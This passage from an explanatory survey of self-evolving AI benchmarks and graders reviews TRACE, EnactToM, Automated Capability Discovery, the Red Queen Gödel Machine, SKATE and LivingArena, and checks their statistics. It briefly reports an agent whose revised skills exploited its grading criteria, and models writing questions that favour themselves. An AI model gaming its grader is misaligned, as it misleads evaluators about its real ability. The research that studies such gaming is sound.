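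The best evidence that the evolved problems aren't vague comes from six experts in competitive programming, who reviewed 207 evolved problems and their 72 seeds without knowing which was which. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the evolved problems harder than the seeds (an average of 3.21 versus 1.83) and slightly clearer (4.83 versus 4.45). They also found 30 categories of algorithm in the evolved problems and 19 in the seeds, though some increase is expected because there were nearly three times as many evolved problems.

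To build LiveCodeBench-Plus, Wu and colleagues had people review the evolved problems for correctness and quality, then kept those that the eight models solved in 5% to 75% of their combined attempts. This left 64 of the 90 evolved problems. They added 27 original LiveCodeBench problems that were also below the 75% limit, for a total of 91. The upper limit lowers the average score by design, so low scores on this set aren't further evidence that the method works. The lower limit removes many broken problems, but it also removes valid problems that current models can't solve, which might be worth keeping in a frontier evaluation.

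The spread of the scores is more informative. The scores range from 27.5% to 62.6%, whereas seven of the eight models scored between 95.7% and 100% on the medium seeds. GPT-5.5's 3.5-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro could still be noise, because there are only 91 problems.

Wu and colleagues also applied the method to SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks. One seed task is to write a program that simulates a pendulum. The evolved task is to find a system's starting state and physical constants from some observations of its motion. Brute force is rarely possible for these tasks, so the pipeline has a model attempt each one up to three times, given only the statement, and requires the best attempt to pass at least half of the hidden tests.

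That threshold seems too low. The target models have to pass every test, so a task whose statement omits a convention that affects a third of the tests can pass the check and then count as hard. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the check is meant to find gaps in the statement, not to certify the science, and that the model may share blind spots with the reference solution it is checking.

### Recording the path to an answer

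A programming problem has a reference solution that anyone can run. A question that an agent answers by searching the web has no such program, so the generator needs another way to establish that its reference answer is correct. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Self-Evolving Agent Benchmarks*, use the path that an agent took to the answer. Their system, TRACE, starts from GAIA, a set of questions that an assistant answers by browsing, reading files and running code. It has three stages:

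1. **Proposal.** A model studies the seed and its solution, looks for the step where a solver is most likely to struggle, and suggests several ways to make the task harder.
2. **Exploration.** An agent follows the original solution, brings in one of the suggestions at a suitable step, and carries on with real tools. It records its reasoning, its actions and what each tool returned. Once it has reached a new answer, it writes a question that leads there.
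3. **Validation.** Another agent repeats every recorded tool call, compares the results with the record, and checks that the reasoning holds together. It also judges whether the new task is harder than the seed. Finally, a solver that has not seen the path attempts the question, and TRACE rejects the question if the solver reliably succeeds.

For example, one seed asks for the name of Taylor Swift's debut album. The agent found the video for a song on the album, identified the actor in it as Tyler Hilton, found the television series he had starred in, and looked up his music. The new question describes Hilton only by the video and a series that began in 2003, and asks for the title of his debut album.

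The recorded path serves the same purpose as the reference solution in BenchEvolver. If the agent invented a fact or misread a page, repeating its steps should expose the mistake. But repeating the steps only shows that one path leads to the answer, and a vague question may have several reasonable answers, each with a sound path.

Guo and colleagues' favorite example may have this fault. In the seed task, the solver looks up the volume of a fish bag in a light-hearted physics paper about feeding a dragon. In the new task, the solver calculates the total weight of fish that someone can carry in a set of "optimally designed" cylinders made from 5 square meters of metal sheet, when no filled cylinder may exceed 80 kilograms. This does change the reasoning required, from a lookup to calculus. But the new task doesn't specify how many cylinders there are or what the design should optimize, so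 a solver who made different assumptions could reason correctly and get another number.

The solver in the last stage doesn't catch this, because it can only reject questions that are too easy. When it fails, TRACE counts the failure as a sign of difficulty, whatever the cause. BenchEvolver handles such failures better, because it triggers a repair when a solver that sees only the problem statement disagrees with the reference solution. A tester using TRACE could similarly check any question on which several solvers agree with one another but not with the reference answer.

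Guo and colleagues tested four models from 2025 on the original GAIA questions and on two rounds of evolved ones:

| Model | Original | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 45.5% | 26.0% | 17.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 41.8% | 24.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.1% | 15.1% | 13.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 25.5% | 19.2% | 17.4% |

Every total score fell in both rounds, but the results varied with the difficulty level of the seed questions. Scores fell most on questions from the easiest level, where GPT-5 mini went from 56.6% to 16.0% by the second round. On questions from the hardest level, its score rose from 19.2% to 37.5%, and Kimi K2's also rose. But the percentages imply that the second round had only eight questions from that level, so 37.5% is three correct answers, and the sample is too small to conclude much from either rise. The percentages also imply 165 original questions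 but only 73 and 69 evolved ones. The totals therefore compare all of GAIA with the minority of questions that survived the filters, rather than the same seeds before and after.

Guo and colleagues cite the models' longer responses as evidence that the new questions require more reasoning. Kimi K2 averaged about 3,200 more tokens per question in the first round and 5,100 more in the second. This evidence is weak because an agent also keeps searching when a question is vague or has no findable answer.

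The mathematics results show that problems can get harder without responses getting longer. After two rounds of evolving problems from AIME, a high-school competition, the smallest of three models fell from 56.7% to 49.3% correct while its responses got shorter. After four rounds, the strongest model fell from 94.0% to 71.7%. Mathematicians could provide better evidence than token counts by solving the evolved problems independently.

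### Showing the generator past failures

The least constrained of these methods gives the generator examples of tasks that models have failed and lets it write new ones. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others know and believe. Two or more agents share a simulated house. Each has private information, can enter only some of the rooms, and can send only a few messages. To succeed, they must work out who needs to know what.

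The generator is a coding agent that receives example tasks from the existing pool. Juneja and colleagues choose what share of these examples are tasks their target models failed, which they call the seed-task failure ratio. They used a ratio of 0.8 for a standard set and 0.9 for a hard set. New tasks join the pool after testing, so later runs can draw on harder examples without any change to the generator.

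The generator sets each task in a new scene with a new goal, so it can't rely on the seed's solution. Juneja and colleagues therefore have it write the goal in a formal language first, then derive the description and the private information from that goal. Two language models score each task on criteria such as whether every agent is needed. The pipeline then tests the task by giving every agent all the private information. If the agents still fail, the pipeline rejects the task, because it is probably broken or tests their handling of objects more than their theory of mind.

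When Juneja and colleagues left out this last check, 51% of the tasks were unsolvable even with full information, and those tasks would all have looked extremely hard. The check alone can't show that the agents could have shared the necessary facts within their message limits, so the real test gives them twice as many turns and messages as the full-information run.

Seven models then attempted each task three times. The table shows the average share of attempts that succeeded.

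| Model | Standard set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 3.3% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.5% | 8.3% |

The hard set was clearly harder for the models that had done well on the standard one. Kimi K2.5's score stayed level and DeepSeek V3.2's improved, but some of their runs were incomplete. Juneja and colleagues counted the missing attempts as failures, which may partly explain DeepSeek's low score on the standard set. The results also rest on fewer tasks than the 150 they describe in each set, since their percentages and standard errors are consistent with 40.

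Juneja and colleagues emphasize that no model passed any hard task on all three attempts. This adds little to the average pass rates, because a model with a 5% chance of passing on each attempt would pass all three on only about one task in 8,000.

It's less clear what made the hard tasks harder. Juneja and colleagues measure a task's depth by the number of layers of knowledge in its goal. "Ann knows that the fridge is open" has one layer, and "Ben knows that Ann knows that the fridge is open" has two. A program counts the layers and rejects any task that doesn't match the requested depth. A manual check of 50 tasks found the depth valid in 49. However, the agents pass if the objects in the house end up in the right state. The layers only determine what each agent must answer afterwards about what the others know, so a correct count doesn't show that an agent failed because the reasoning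 was deep.

The models answered those questions better on the hard set, averaging 45% correct, compared with 19% on the standard set. So the generator's use of failed examples didn't make it harder for the models to report what the others knew. The added difficulty may lie in acting on that knowledge. Juneja and colleagues read 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination. In one, an agent knew which cabinet its partners needed, but told them only after the partners had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong cabinet.

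## Having an evaluator model invent the tasks

A generator that works from seed tasks stays close to what people have already thought of testing. Automated Capability Discovery starts from a few trivial tasks, such as repeating "Hello, world!", and the evaluator model invents the rest. Lu and colleagues built it to find strengths and weaknesses that no benchmark covers. But its results are harder to check, because there is no seed solution or recorded path to show that a task is sound.

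### One task through the loop

One published task gives GPT-4o a sentence about a quick brown fox that jumps over a lazy dog. GPT-4o must reverse the order of the words, capitalize the first letter of each word, and replace "dog" with "cat". The loop produces and uses such tasks in six steps:

1. **Archive.** The evaluator model receives the code of an earlier task that the subject model passed, along with short summaries of other tasks.
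2. **Proposal.** It writes a new task family as a short Python program. One function stores the data for two tasks, another turns the data into instructions, and a third scores the response as 0 or 1. The scoring function can check the answer itself or ask GPT-4o to judge it.
3. **Self-reflection.** The subject tries the tasks, and the evaluator model sees the result. It then has up to five rounds to fix errors, remove ambiguities and adjust the difficulty.
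4. **Novelty filter.** The system finds the five most similar families in the archive, and GPT-4o decides whether the new one is "interestingly new" compared with them.
5. **Repeated trials.** The subject makes five attempts and needs a success rate of at least 60% to pass. The archive keeps both passes and failures.
6. **Report.** After the last round, a program groups the families by similarity. The evaluator model picks up to three surprising successes and three surprising failures from each group, explains them, and writes an overall summary.

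GPT-4o answered the fox task with "Dog. Lazy The Over Jumps Fox Brown Quick The". Lu and colleagues present this as a puzzling failure to follow simple instructions, because the answer doesn't contain "cat". However, the second change had already turned "dog" into "Dog". A case-sensitive program that makes the three changes in order would find no "dog" to replace and would return exactly what GPT-4o wrote. Many people would still expect "cat", so both answers are defensible. The self-reflection step is supposed to catch this kind of ambiguity.

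Other failures hold up better. Asked to start from 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, GPT-4o answered 10 instead of 12.

The 60% threshold is crude for tasks near the frontier. A subject whose true success rate is 60% would fail the five-attempt test about a third of the time. A frontier evaluation should therefore record the number of successes as well as whether the subject passed.

The final report also needs a human editor. When Lu and colleagues asked people which results surprised them, the respondents marked 37% of the tasks, too many to be useful. The model's predictions of what would surprise people were no better, so the researchers chose the paper's examples by hand.

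Even some of those examples look wrong. In one supposed failure, GPT-4o built a cipher from animal names when the instructions asked for colors, but the encoding itself has no errors. In two more examples from the same appendix, the response also answers a different request. Each family has two tasks, so the appendix probably pairs the instructions for one with the response to the other.

### What the runs found

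GPT-4o produced 1,330 task families in 5,000 rounds of testing itself, and these fell into 25 groups. The run cost $450, or about 34 cents per family kept. At the end of the run, about 20% of proposals passed the novelty filter, so GPT-4o was still generating tasks that it classified as new.

Lu and colleagues then changed the subject model and the evaluator model in turn. The last column of the table combines the pass rates they report for each group.

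| Evaluator model | Subject model | Families kept | Groups | Families passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 | 89% |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | 1,395 | 27 | 75% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 | 90% |

These runs mostly found tasks that the subjects could already do. In the first run, GPT-4o passed every family about recipes, legal texts, metaphors and dialogue. The only group near its frontier was advanced mathematics, where it passed 17 of 31 families. The evaluator model could adjust difficulty, but nothing in the loop required a particular pass rate. A tester looking for the frontier could add a rule like BenchEvolver's, which keeps a problem only if the target models fail it more often than they fail the seed problem.

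Lu and colleagues also gave all 1,330 families from the first run to Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, with the same instructions and scoring. Llama fell furthest behind GPT-4o on multi-step reasoning and came closer in creative writing. The comparison is fair because both models took the same tasks. But the evaluator model had adjusted those tasks to GPT-4o, so many may have been too hard to locate Llama's own frontier.

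The separate run with Llama as the subject produced tasks that suited Llama better. Llama scored 92% on the coding families in that run, and GPT-4o scored 95% on those in its own run, but the tasks were different, so the scores don't show that the two models are nearly equal at coding.

All three models date from 2024, so these pass rates are weak evidence about current agents. Lu and colleagues also limited each response to 1,000 tokens and tested only single exchanges of text, without tools. The loop could run with newer models. BenchEvolver and EnactToM used newer models to generate tasks in 2026, though each worked within a narrow range and with stronger checks. Automated Capability Discovery needs a better grader at least as much as a stronger task writer, and other projects from 2026 have worked on improving the grader.

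### What counts as new

GPT-4o's instructions for the novelty filter list four possible reasons to call a family new: its topic, its difficulty, the capability it tests and whether the subject passed. A family can therefore get through the filter because its topic is new, even if it requires no new ability.

This probably happened often when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the tasks. The filter accepted 57% of its proposals, compared with 27% of GPT-4o's. Nine of its 46 groups have "quantum" in their names, ranging from quantum biology to quantum-inspired music, and together they contain 633 families. A model that can write a plausible page about quantum-inspired music can probably write one about quantum-inspired storytelling.

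A better test of novelty would use models' results instead of task descriptions. The tester could run a dozen models on a sample of old and new task families. If she can predict from the old results which models will pass a new family, that family adds very little information about the models, even though its topic is new.

Lu and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o run three times with different random seeds, for 500 rounds each, and got a similar spread of tasks. They take this as evidence of a stable "capability signature" for the subject. But the broad categories stayed much the same when Llama replaced GPT-4o as the subject, and changed considerably when Claude replaced GPT-4o as the evaluator. The signature seems to reflect the topics the evaluator tends to write about at least as much as the subject's abilities.

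Some gaps in coverage follow from the setup. The tasks can't use files or the internet, so the loop can't show that an agent loses track of a long programming job. Other gaps come from the evaluator model's training data. Lu and colleagues highlight GPT-4o's solution to a variant of Einstein's riddle, a puzzle about neighbors with different houses, drinks and pets. They could not find the variant online. They describe it as having 17 clues, but the version in their appendix has 15 and looks like the classic puzzle about who owns the zebra, so GPT-4o may have remembered the answer. An evaluator model that invents tasks from memory can reintroduce contamination even if no one leaks a test.

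The hardest weaknesses to find are those the evaluator model shares. People discovered by trial and error that models miscounted the r's in "strawberry". An evaluator model with the same weakness could propose that task and record the wrong reference answer, unless it used a program to count.

Lu and colleagues suggest using several evaluator models. The overlap between the weaknesses they find would also give a rough estimate of how many they miss. If one model finds 100 weaknesses, another finds 80, and 40 are on both lists, the two have found 140 different weaknesses, and the standard capture-recapture estimate of the total is 100 × 80 / 40 = 200. This assumes the two models search independently. Models trained on similar text will tend to find the same weaknesses, so the true total is probably higher.

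### How far people agreed with the grader

The people who checked the tasks and the grading from the first run had used chatbots before. Lu and colleagues paid them 25 cents per task and allowed two minutes for each. Their pay averaged $15.79 an hour, which works out to just under a minute per task.

The figure of 92.2% valid tasks comes from asking participants whether the instructions made sense and matched the task description. They did not check the scoring code or whether the task had exactly one right answer, so most of them would probably have approved the fox task. The figure is good evidence that the tasks were readable, but not that they were solvable or had correct reference answers.

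Lu and colleagues measured agreement on grading with the F1 score, which combines two proportions:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the grader's passes that people also accept. Recall is the share of human-accepted responses that the grader passes. The F1 score was 0.86, and the grader was somewhat more lenient than the participants.

A poor grader can have an F1 of 0.86 when most responses are good. Suppose people accept 80 of 100 responses, and the grader passes 85, including 71 of those 80. Its precision is 84%, its recall is 89%, and its F1 is 0.86, but it has passed 14 of the 20 bad responses. A grader that passed everything would have an F1 of 0.89. Lu and colleagues call their F1 figures class-balanced, which may mean that they corrected for this. A tester should still check how many bad responses the grader passes and how many good ones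 it rejects.

As the rated difficulty rose, the automatic pass rate stayed roughly level while the share of responses that people accepted fell steeply, so agreement dropped on the hardest tasks. If the people were right, the grader passed more and more wrong answers as the tasks got harder. But people can't reliably judge specialized work in a minute, so the survey doesn't establish whether they or the grader were wrong. Having experts solve the hard tasks themselves would be a much better check.

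False passes distort scores most at the frontier because agents give more wrong answers there. Suppose a grader passes 30% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. If an agent gets 95% of the easy tasks right, its measured score is 92%. If it gets 20% of the hard tasks right, its measured score is 43%, and more than half of those passes are false. An adaptive loop using these scores would treat the hard tasks as near the agent's frontier when they are well beyond it.

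### Grading with programs and with models

A grading program gives the same result every time, and anyone can inspect it. In formal mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step. But a program can also reject a correct answer in an unexpected form, or consistently grade against a reference answer that is wrong.

Automated Capability Discovery instructs the evaluator model to use the GPT-4o judge unless code would grade the task better. In one sample task family, the model being tested must write a story of at least 200 words with a clear beginning, middle and end, and the judge checks both the length and the plot. A program could count the words, so the judge would only need to assess the plot.

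Without a reference answer, the judge has to work out what is correct. In a task that Lu and colleagues highlight as a surprising success, GPT-4o had to describe an object, given three views of it. The front view is a square with a triangle on top, and the side view is a rectangle with a triangle on top. GPT-4o described a plain pyramid, and the system recorded a success, although a plain pyramid would look like a triangle from both sides. The views also seem to contradict each other, since the front view implies a height of 7 units and the side view implies 5, so the task may have no correct answer.

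The judge also marked correct answers wrong. For example, it failed GPT-4o for giving the volume of a truncated cone as 490π/3. The task had asked for a detailed solution, but the harness passes on only the text after "Answer:", so the judge may never have received the working. Lu and colleagues say that fragile answer extraction can cause such errors.

*Grading the Grader* (2026) shows how much a grader's accuracy can depend on how it finds the final answer in an agent's output. It compares a strict pattern-matching program with a model grader on the output of data-analysis agents. Neither grader passed a wrong answer in the sample. The model grader, which read the whole output, recognized 70 of the 72 correct answers. The strict program's recall rose by 60 percentage points when it looked for the answer near certain keywords instead of taking the last number in the output.

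In that study, the graders could compare the output with a known answer. Checking whether two answers match is much easier than solving a hard problem, so the same model might judge far worse without a reference answer. So when a task has no program to grade it, the evaluator model should supply a reference answer, and the tester should check that answer separately.

### Graders that change along with the agent

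A grader that can judge today's agents may be too weak to judge later ones, so several research groups now revise the grader as the agent improves. But *DecoEvo*, which revises both an agent's instructions and a model that writes grading criteria, warns against choosing new criteria by the agent's score, because the score may rise only because the criteria have become easier to meet. Testers need a check from outside this revision process to tell whether the agent has improved or the grading has become more lenient.

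Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Grader?*, build a grader from small detectors, each for one kind of flaw. A search over combinations of detectors favors those that agree with ten reference examples. It also uses the consensus among candidate graders on unlabeled outputs. The researchers use a separate set of labeled examples only to audit the result. Meanwhile, the agent revises its skills, which are stored instructions for particular jobs.

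Ten examples is a small set for a search that tries many combinations. A grader that is right 75% of the time has a 5.6% chance of matching all ten, so among 100 unrelated graders of that quality, about six would do so. The held-out examples can expose these lucky matches, as long as the search never uses those examples.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on code generation, database queries and report writing. On held-out tasks, the agent's improvement under the evolving grader was 88% to 110% of its improvement under the true answers or the best available criteria. For example, if using the true answers raised a score from 50 to 60, using the evolving grader would raise it to between 58.8 and 61. When Zhang and colleagues removed the safeguards based on reference examples, the grader collapsed and detected nothing useful.

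The safeguards didn't prevent every problem. In report writing, an independent judge found that the agent's revised skills exploited the grading criteria. After Zhang and colleagues added one detector to fix this, a judge given the task preferred the revised reports to the originals in 77% of the pairs where it chose one.

The fixed reference has a more formal role in the work of Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*. Their system searches for better agents by having a model edit the code of both the agents and their graders. It works in periods called epochs:

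1. The system freezes one grader for the whole epoch and uses it to score all the agents.
2. The search also produces rival graders. The system tests them on an anchor, here a fixed set of examples with known labels, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of the epoch, the best rival replaces the current grader if it has a higher score on the anchor. A tie leaves the current grader in place.
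4. After a replacement, the system erases every agent score that depended on the old grader. It regrades stored work with the new one when the search needs it.

The anchor score in step 3 is deliberately cautious. For a grader with s correct and f incorrect verdicts, the score is a low percentile, such as the fifth, of the Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution, which describes how accurate the grader might be. A grader with 85 correct verdicts out of 100 scores about 0.78. One with 9 out of 10 scores only about 0.64, so a few lucky verdicts aren't enough for it to replace the first.

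Step 4 avoids combining verdicts from different graders in one total. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores, the ranking of agents barely changed after a replacement (the correlation with the old ranking was at least 0.90). The rankings changed much more when they erased the old scores.

Regrading everything after each new verdict would take about 500,000 regradings in a run with 1,000 verdicts. Iacob and colleagues instead place the possible replacement points at exponentially growing intervals. If each interval is twice as long as the last, the run needs at most 2,000 regradings, even if the system regrades all earlier work at every point.

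An evaluation can lack a fixed reference even if its judge never changes. *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* freezes a small judge but trains another model to write new criteria for each question. The training rewards criteria that lead the judge to rank pairs of answers correctly, and all the pairs come from the model being trained. This can produce useful training data without human labels. In an evaluation, though, nothing outside the system would reveal a mistake shared by the answers and the criteria.

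### What a score means after the grader changes

When the grader changes, an agent's score can fall even though its work is the same. Iacob and colleagues therefore compare their paper-writing agents only within an epoch, or by giving the finished papers to a fixed panel of automated reviewers. The table shows how many papers each panel reviewer accepted from the best agent developed under a fixed reviewer and from the best agent developed under changing reviewers.

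| Reviewer | Papers accepted, fixed-reviewer writer | Papers accepted, changing-reviewer writer |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer from an earlier project, Sakana | 1% | 5% |
| Reviewer from an earlier self-improvement project | 12% | 40% |
| Reviewer evolved in the fixed-reviewer search | 64% | 86% |
| Reviewer evolved to be strict on AI-written papers | 10% | 31% |

The four reviewers accepted between 1% and 64% of the same writer's papers, so an acceptance rate means little unless we know the reviewer. The comparison between writers is more reliable because the second writer did better under all four reviewers, although its lead under the Sakana reviewer is within sampling error. Its search also used about five times as many tokens, but a writer from the same search with nearly equal token use had a similar average. No human experts read the papers, so all four reviewers could share a preference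 that people don't have.

The results for mathematical proofs were weaker. The best proof-writing agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a hand-designed system, and the difference was smaller than the standard error. The apparent lead came from a grader on the panel that had evolved alongside the agent. Without that grader, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08.

*Autorubric* (2026) ran a simple version of this check. It used one model's grades to revise an agent's instructions for writing reviews, then had a different model grade new reviews. The score still rose from 0.58 to 0.74, close to the 0.78 achieved with instructions prepared by experts. The two models could share a bias, but the result rules out a gain that appears only in the original model's grades.

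Sometimes the tester changes the criterion on purpose. Iacob and colleagues found that the reviewer from the fixed search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. To correct this, they rewarded later reviewers for rejecting the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted. The new objective weighted accuracy on good papers from the anchor at one half, accuracy on bad ones at one quarter, and rejection of the AI-written papers at one quarter.

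The resulting reviewer accepted human and AI-written papers at similar rates and judged 80% of the anchor papers correctly. But the objective counts accepting any AI-written paper in that collection as a mistake, and nobody had checked whether some deserved acceptance. Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good. The reviewer was also generally stricter than people, accepting 32% of papers on a dataset where people had accepted half.

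The anchor limits how far a grader can improve. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a noisy or biased anchor lets graders drift, while a good one ties them to the distinctions already in its labels. In a blog post about an earlier version of the work, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues also describe their results as early and based on short runs.

The anchor needs examples as difficult as the work the agent now produces. A grader can match experts' labels on every school-level proof in its anchor and still miss a subtle error in a research-level one. Each time the tasks get harder, the tester should have experts label some of the new responses, add them to the anchor, and report the grader's accuracy on them separately. She should also store every response, so that she can regrade the old agents' work with a new grader before comparing old and new agents' scores.

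## Having models test one another

Automated Capability Discovery relies on one evaluator model, so the test has the same blind spots as that model. A tester can make the test less dependent on any one model by having several take turns setting and solving tasks. The model setting a task tries to write one that it can solve but the others cannot.

Henniger and Poesia (2026) compare having models test one another to the mathematical duels of sixteenth-century Italy, in which mathematicians set each other problems (*The Token Games*). Niccolò Tartaglia's win over Antonio Maria Fior revealed that Tartaglia had found a general way to solve cubic equations. Famous hard problems were of little use in a duel, because the opponent might already know the solutions.

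In theory, such a contest gets harder as the models improve, because better models can write harder tasks and need them to beat better rivals, so there is no maximum score. In practice, the models must be able to write tasks that are both hard and sound, and most are much better at solving tasks than at writing them.

### One round of SKATE

In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025) had six models compete for 50 rounds. To answer each question, a model must predict what a short Python program will print. One program numbers the letters of "hello" from 0 and adds up the positions of the letters whose character code is above 108. The code for "l" is exactly 108, so only the "o" at position 4 counts, and the program prints 4.

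Each round has six steps:

1. **Setting.** Each model writes a program. It can see its own earlier questions and how well it answered them. The prompt asks for the hardest program whose output the model can still predict at least 55% of the time.
2. **Finding the answer.** The harness runs the program. If it runs without an error, whatever it prints is the reference answer.
3. **Distractors.** The setter supplies nine different wrong answers.
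4. **Similarity check.** Another model converts each program into a list of numbers, so that similar programs get similar lists. The distance between two lists is 1 minus their cosine similarity, and it must exceed 0.336 between the new question and every earlier question from the same setter. A setter that fails any of these checks three times contributes no question to the round.
5. **Answering.** All six models, including the setter, answer each question as multiple choice. They see the right answer and three of the nine distractors in random order. The harness repeats this with new distractors and a new order until the standard error of the model's success rate falls below 0.05.
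6. **Rating.** The harness compares the success rates of every pair of models and updates their skill ratings.

The repetition in step 5 is necessary because both the choice of distractors and their order strongly affect whether a model picks the right answer. It also takes many attempts, about 100 at a single question for a model that is right half the time and 36 for one that is right 90% of the time. One weakness of the stopping rule is that sampling stops if a model gets its whole first batch right, however small the batch, because the formula then gives a standard error of zero.

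The ratings come from TrueSkill, a system that describes each player's skill by a mean and an uncertainty. In SKATE, every model starts with a mean of 25 and an uncertainty of 8.3. Two models draw if their success rates differ by less than 0.05, and otherwise the higher rate wins. A win raises the winner's mean and lowers the loser's, with larger changes when the result is surprising or the models' uncertainties are still high. With TrueSkill's usual settings, and ignoring draws, a win between two new models moves their means to about 29.2 and 20.8 and reduces both uncertainties to 7.2.

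### What the SKATE rankings show

The table shows the final ratings next to the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of academic knowledge.

| Model | SKATE rating | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.7 | 83.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 25.7 | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 77.9% |
| GPT-4o | 24.1 | 77.9% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 21.8 | 42.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 21.7 | 62.1% |

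Sonnet 4 is well ahead, and the next three models are close together. The two Haiku models have almost the same rating, although they are 20 points apart on MMLU-Pro. Predicting a program's output is a narrow skill, so the ranking shouldn't be used as a measure of general ability.

Questions from weaker models could be used to rank stronger ones. Gould and colleagues had the bottom four models play a game among themselves, then gave the resulting questions to Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4. The questions separated the two Sonnets, and the ranking changed little when both joined the game and wrote their own questions.

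This works because the computer finds the answer, so the setter doesn't have to know it. Haiku 3.5, an extreme case, wrote programs that were difficult for every model, including itself. It never wrote a valid question that it could answer more than 55% of the time, yet it was better at stumping its rivals than at answering their questions.

Sonnet 3.5 was only slightly better than the best of the four setters, however, so the result doesn't show that these four could rank today's models. The method also needs a program that can supply the answer, which most tasks don't have. Gould and colleagues acknowledge that an agent allowed to run code can solve every SKATE question instantly, so this version only suits models without tools.

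Gould and colleagues also report that models can write questions that favor themselves. They kept only the questions that the setter answered correctly more than 55% of the time. Of the five models with questions left, four did best, relative to their rivals, on their own questions.

Much of this could come from the filter. Suppose all the models were equally good and each could answer a random half of the questions. If we keep only the questions that the setter can answer, the setter scores 100% on its own questions and its rivals score 50%, even though it did nothing to favor itself. A fairer comparison would apply the same filter to every model's questions. For example, it would check whether GPT-4o leads its rivals by more on its own questions that it passed than on Gemini's questions that it passed. If so, a model could improve its rating just by getting more questions accepted than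 its rivals.

### Penalizing bad questions

Chen, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *LivingArena*, let models ask about anything with a checkable answer, from physics to grammar. No program can settle most of these questions, so they use model judges instead. In each match, one model asks questions and another answers them, for ten rounds:

1. The questioner reviews the earlier questions, answers and results. It then writes a question, a reference answer and a procedure for verifying that answer.
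2. Three judges, which are models that don't compete, examine all of this. One vote against the question is enough to reject it.
3. The answerer sees only the question and responds.
4. The judges compare the response with the reference answer, and the majority decides.

A questioner loses a point when the judges reject its question. If they accept it, a correct response earns the answerer a point, and a wrong one, which Chen and colleagues call a hit, earns the questioner a point. The third hit in the same subject area earns only half a point, and later ones earn 0.2, to discourage questioners from repeating one successful attack. This limit doesn't apply in the last two rounds, when the questioner has the most information about its opponent.

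The two models then swap roles, and the one with more points over both matches wins the game. Chen and colleagues turn the results into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

The actual score is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. After each game, A's rating changes by 32 times the difference between its actual and expected scores. All models start at 1500, so when two models that haven't played before meet, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16.

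Ten models played four games against each opponent, for a total of 3,600 rounds. The table shows how often each model's questions produced a hit, how often the judges rejected its questions, and how often it answered other models' questions correctly.

| Model | Hits | Rejected questions | Correct answers | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.1% | 9.7% | 98.6% | 1688 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0% | 8.1% | 97.4% | 1656 |
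| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17.2% | 10.6% | 96.0% | 1582 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7.8% | 10.8% | 96.3% | 1559 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5.3% | 13.1% | 97.6% | 1551 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 91.3% | 1492 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.6% | 17.8% | 84.7% | 1430 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.3% | 20.8% | 88.1% | 1401 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.7% | 22.2% | 66.6% | 1322 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.1% | 20.8% | 64.7% | 1320 |

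GPT-5.5 did best at both writing and answering questions, but some other models were good at only one. DeepSeek V4 Flash was the second most accurate at answering, but its own questions rarely stumped other models. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 91.3% of questions correctly, but the judges rejected 30.0% of the questions it wrote, the highest share for any model.

Chen and colleagues read the rejected questions and found that the models that wrote them often had the necessary subject knowledge. Sometimes a model submitted an answer that contradicted its own calculations. The answers to some programming questions depended on which version of a language the answerer assumed. In other cases, the model identified a flaw while verifying its question and corrected its reasoning, but left the question unchanged.

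The required format may encourage that last mistake. A model has to write its question before the verification, so it can correct the question only if it does its checking earlier, in hidden reasoning. If the harness allowed one revision, we could see how much of the 30.0% comes from poor judgment and how much from having to write the question first.

The judges probably also reject some good questions, because they are told to reject a question when in doubt and a single rejection is enough to exclude it. If each judge wrongly rejected 5% of good questions, independently of the others, the panel would reject 14% of them. Chen and colleagues have not yet had experts check the verdicts.

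The models' settings also affect the ranking. GPT-5.2 ran with reasoning off and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with minimal reasoning, while most of the others used medium or high. The low ratings of these two models are therefore weak evidence about what they could do with more reasoning. If each model answered about the same number of questions, these two account for nearly three fifths of all hits in the tournament.

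Small gaps in the Elo column also mean little. A different result in one late game between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would change the gap between them by 64 points, twice its current size.

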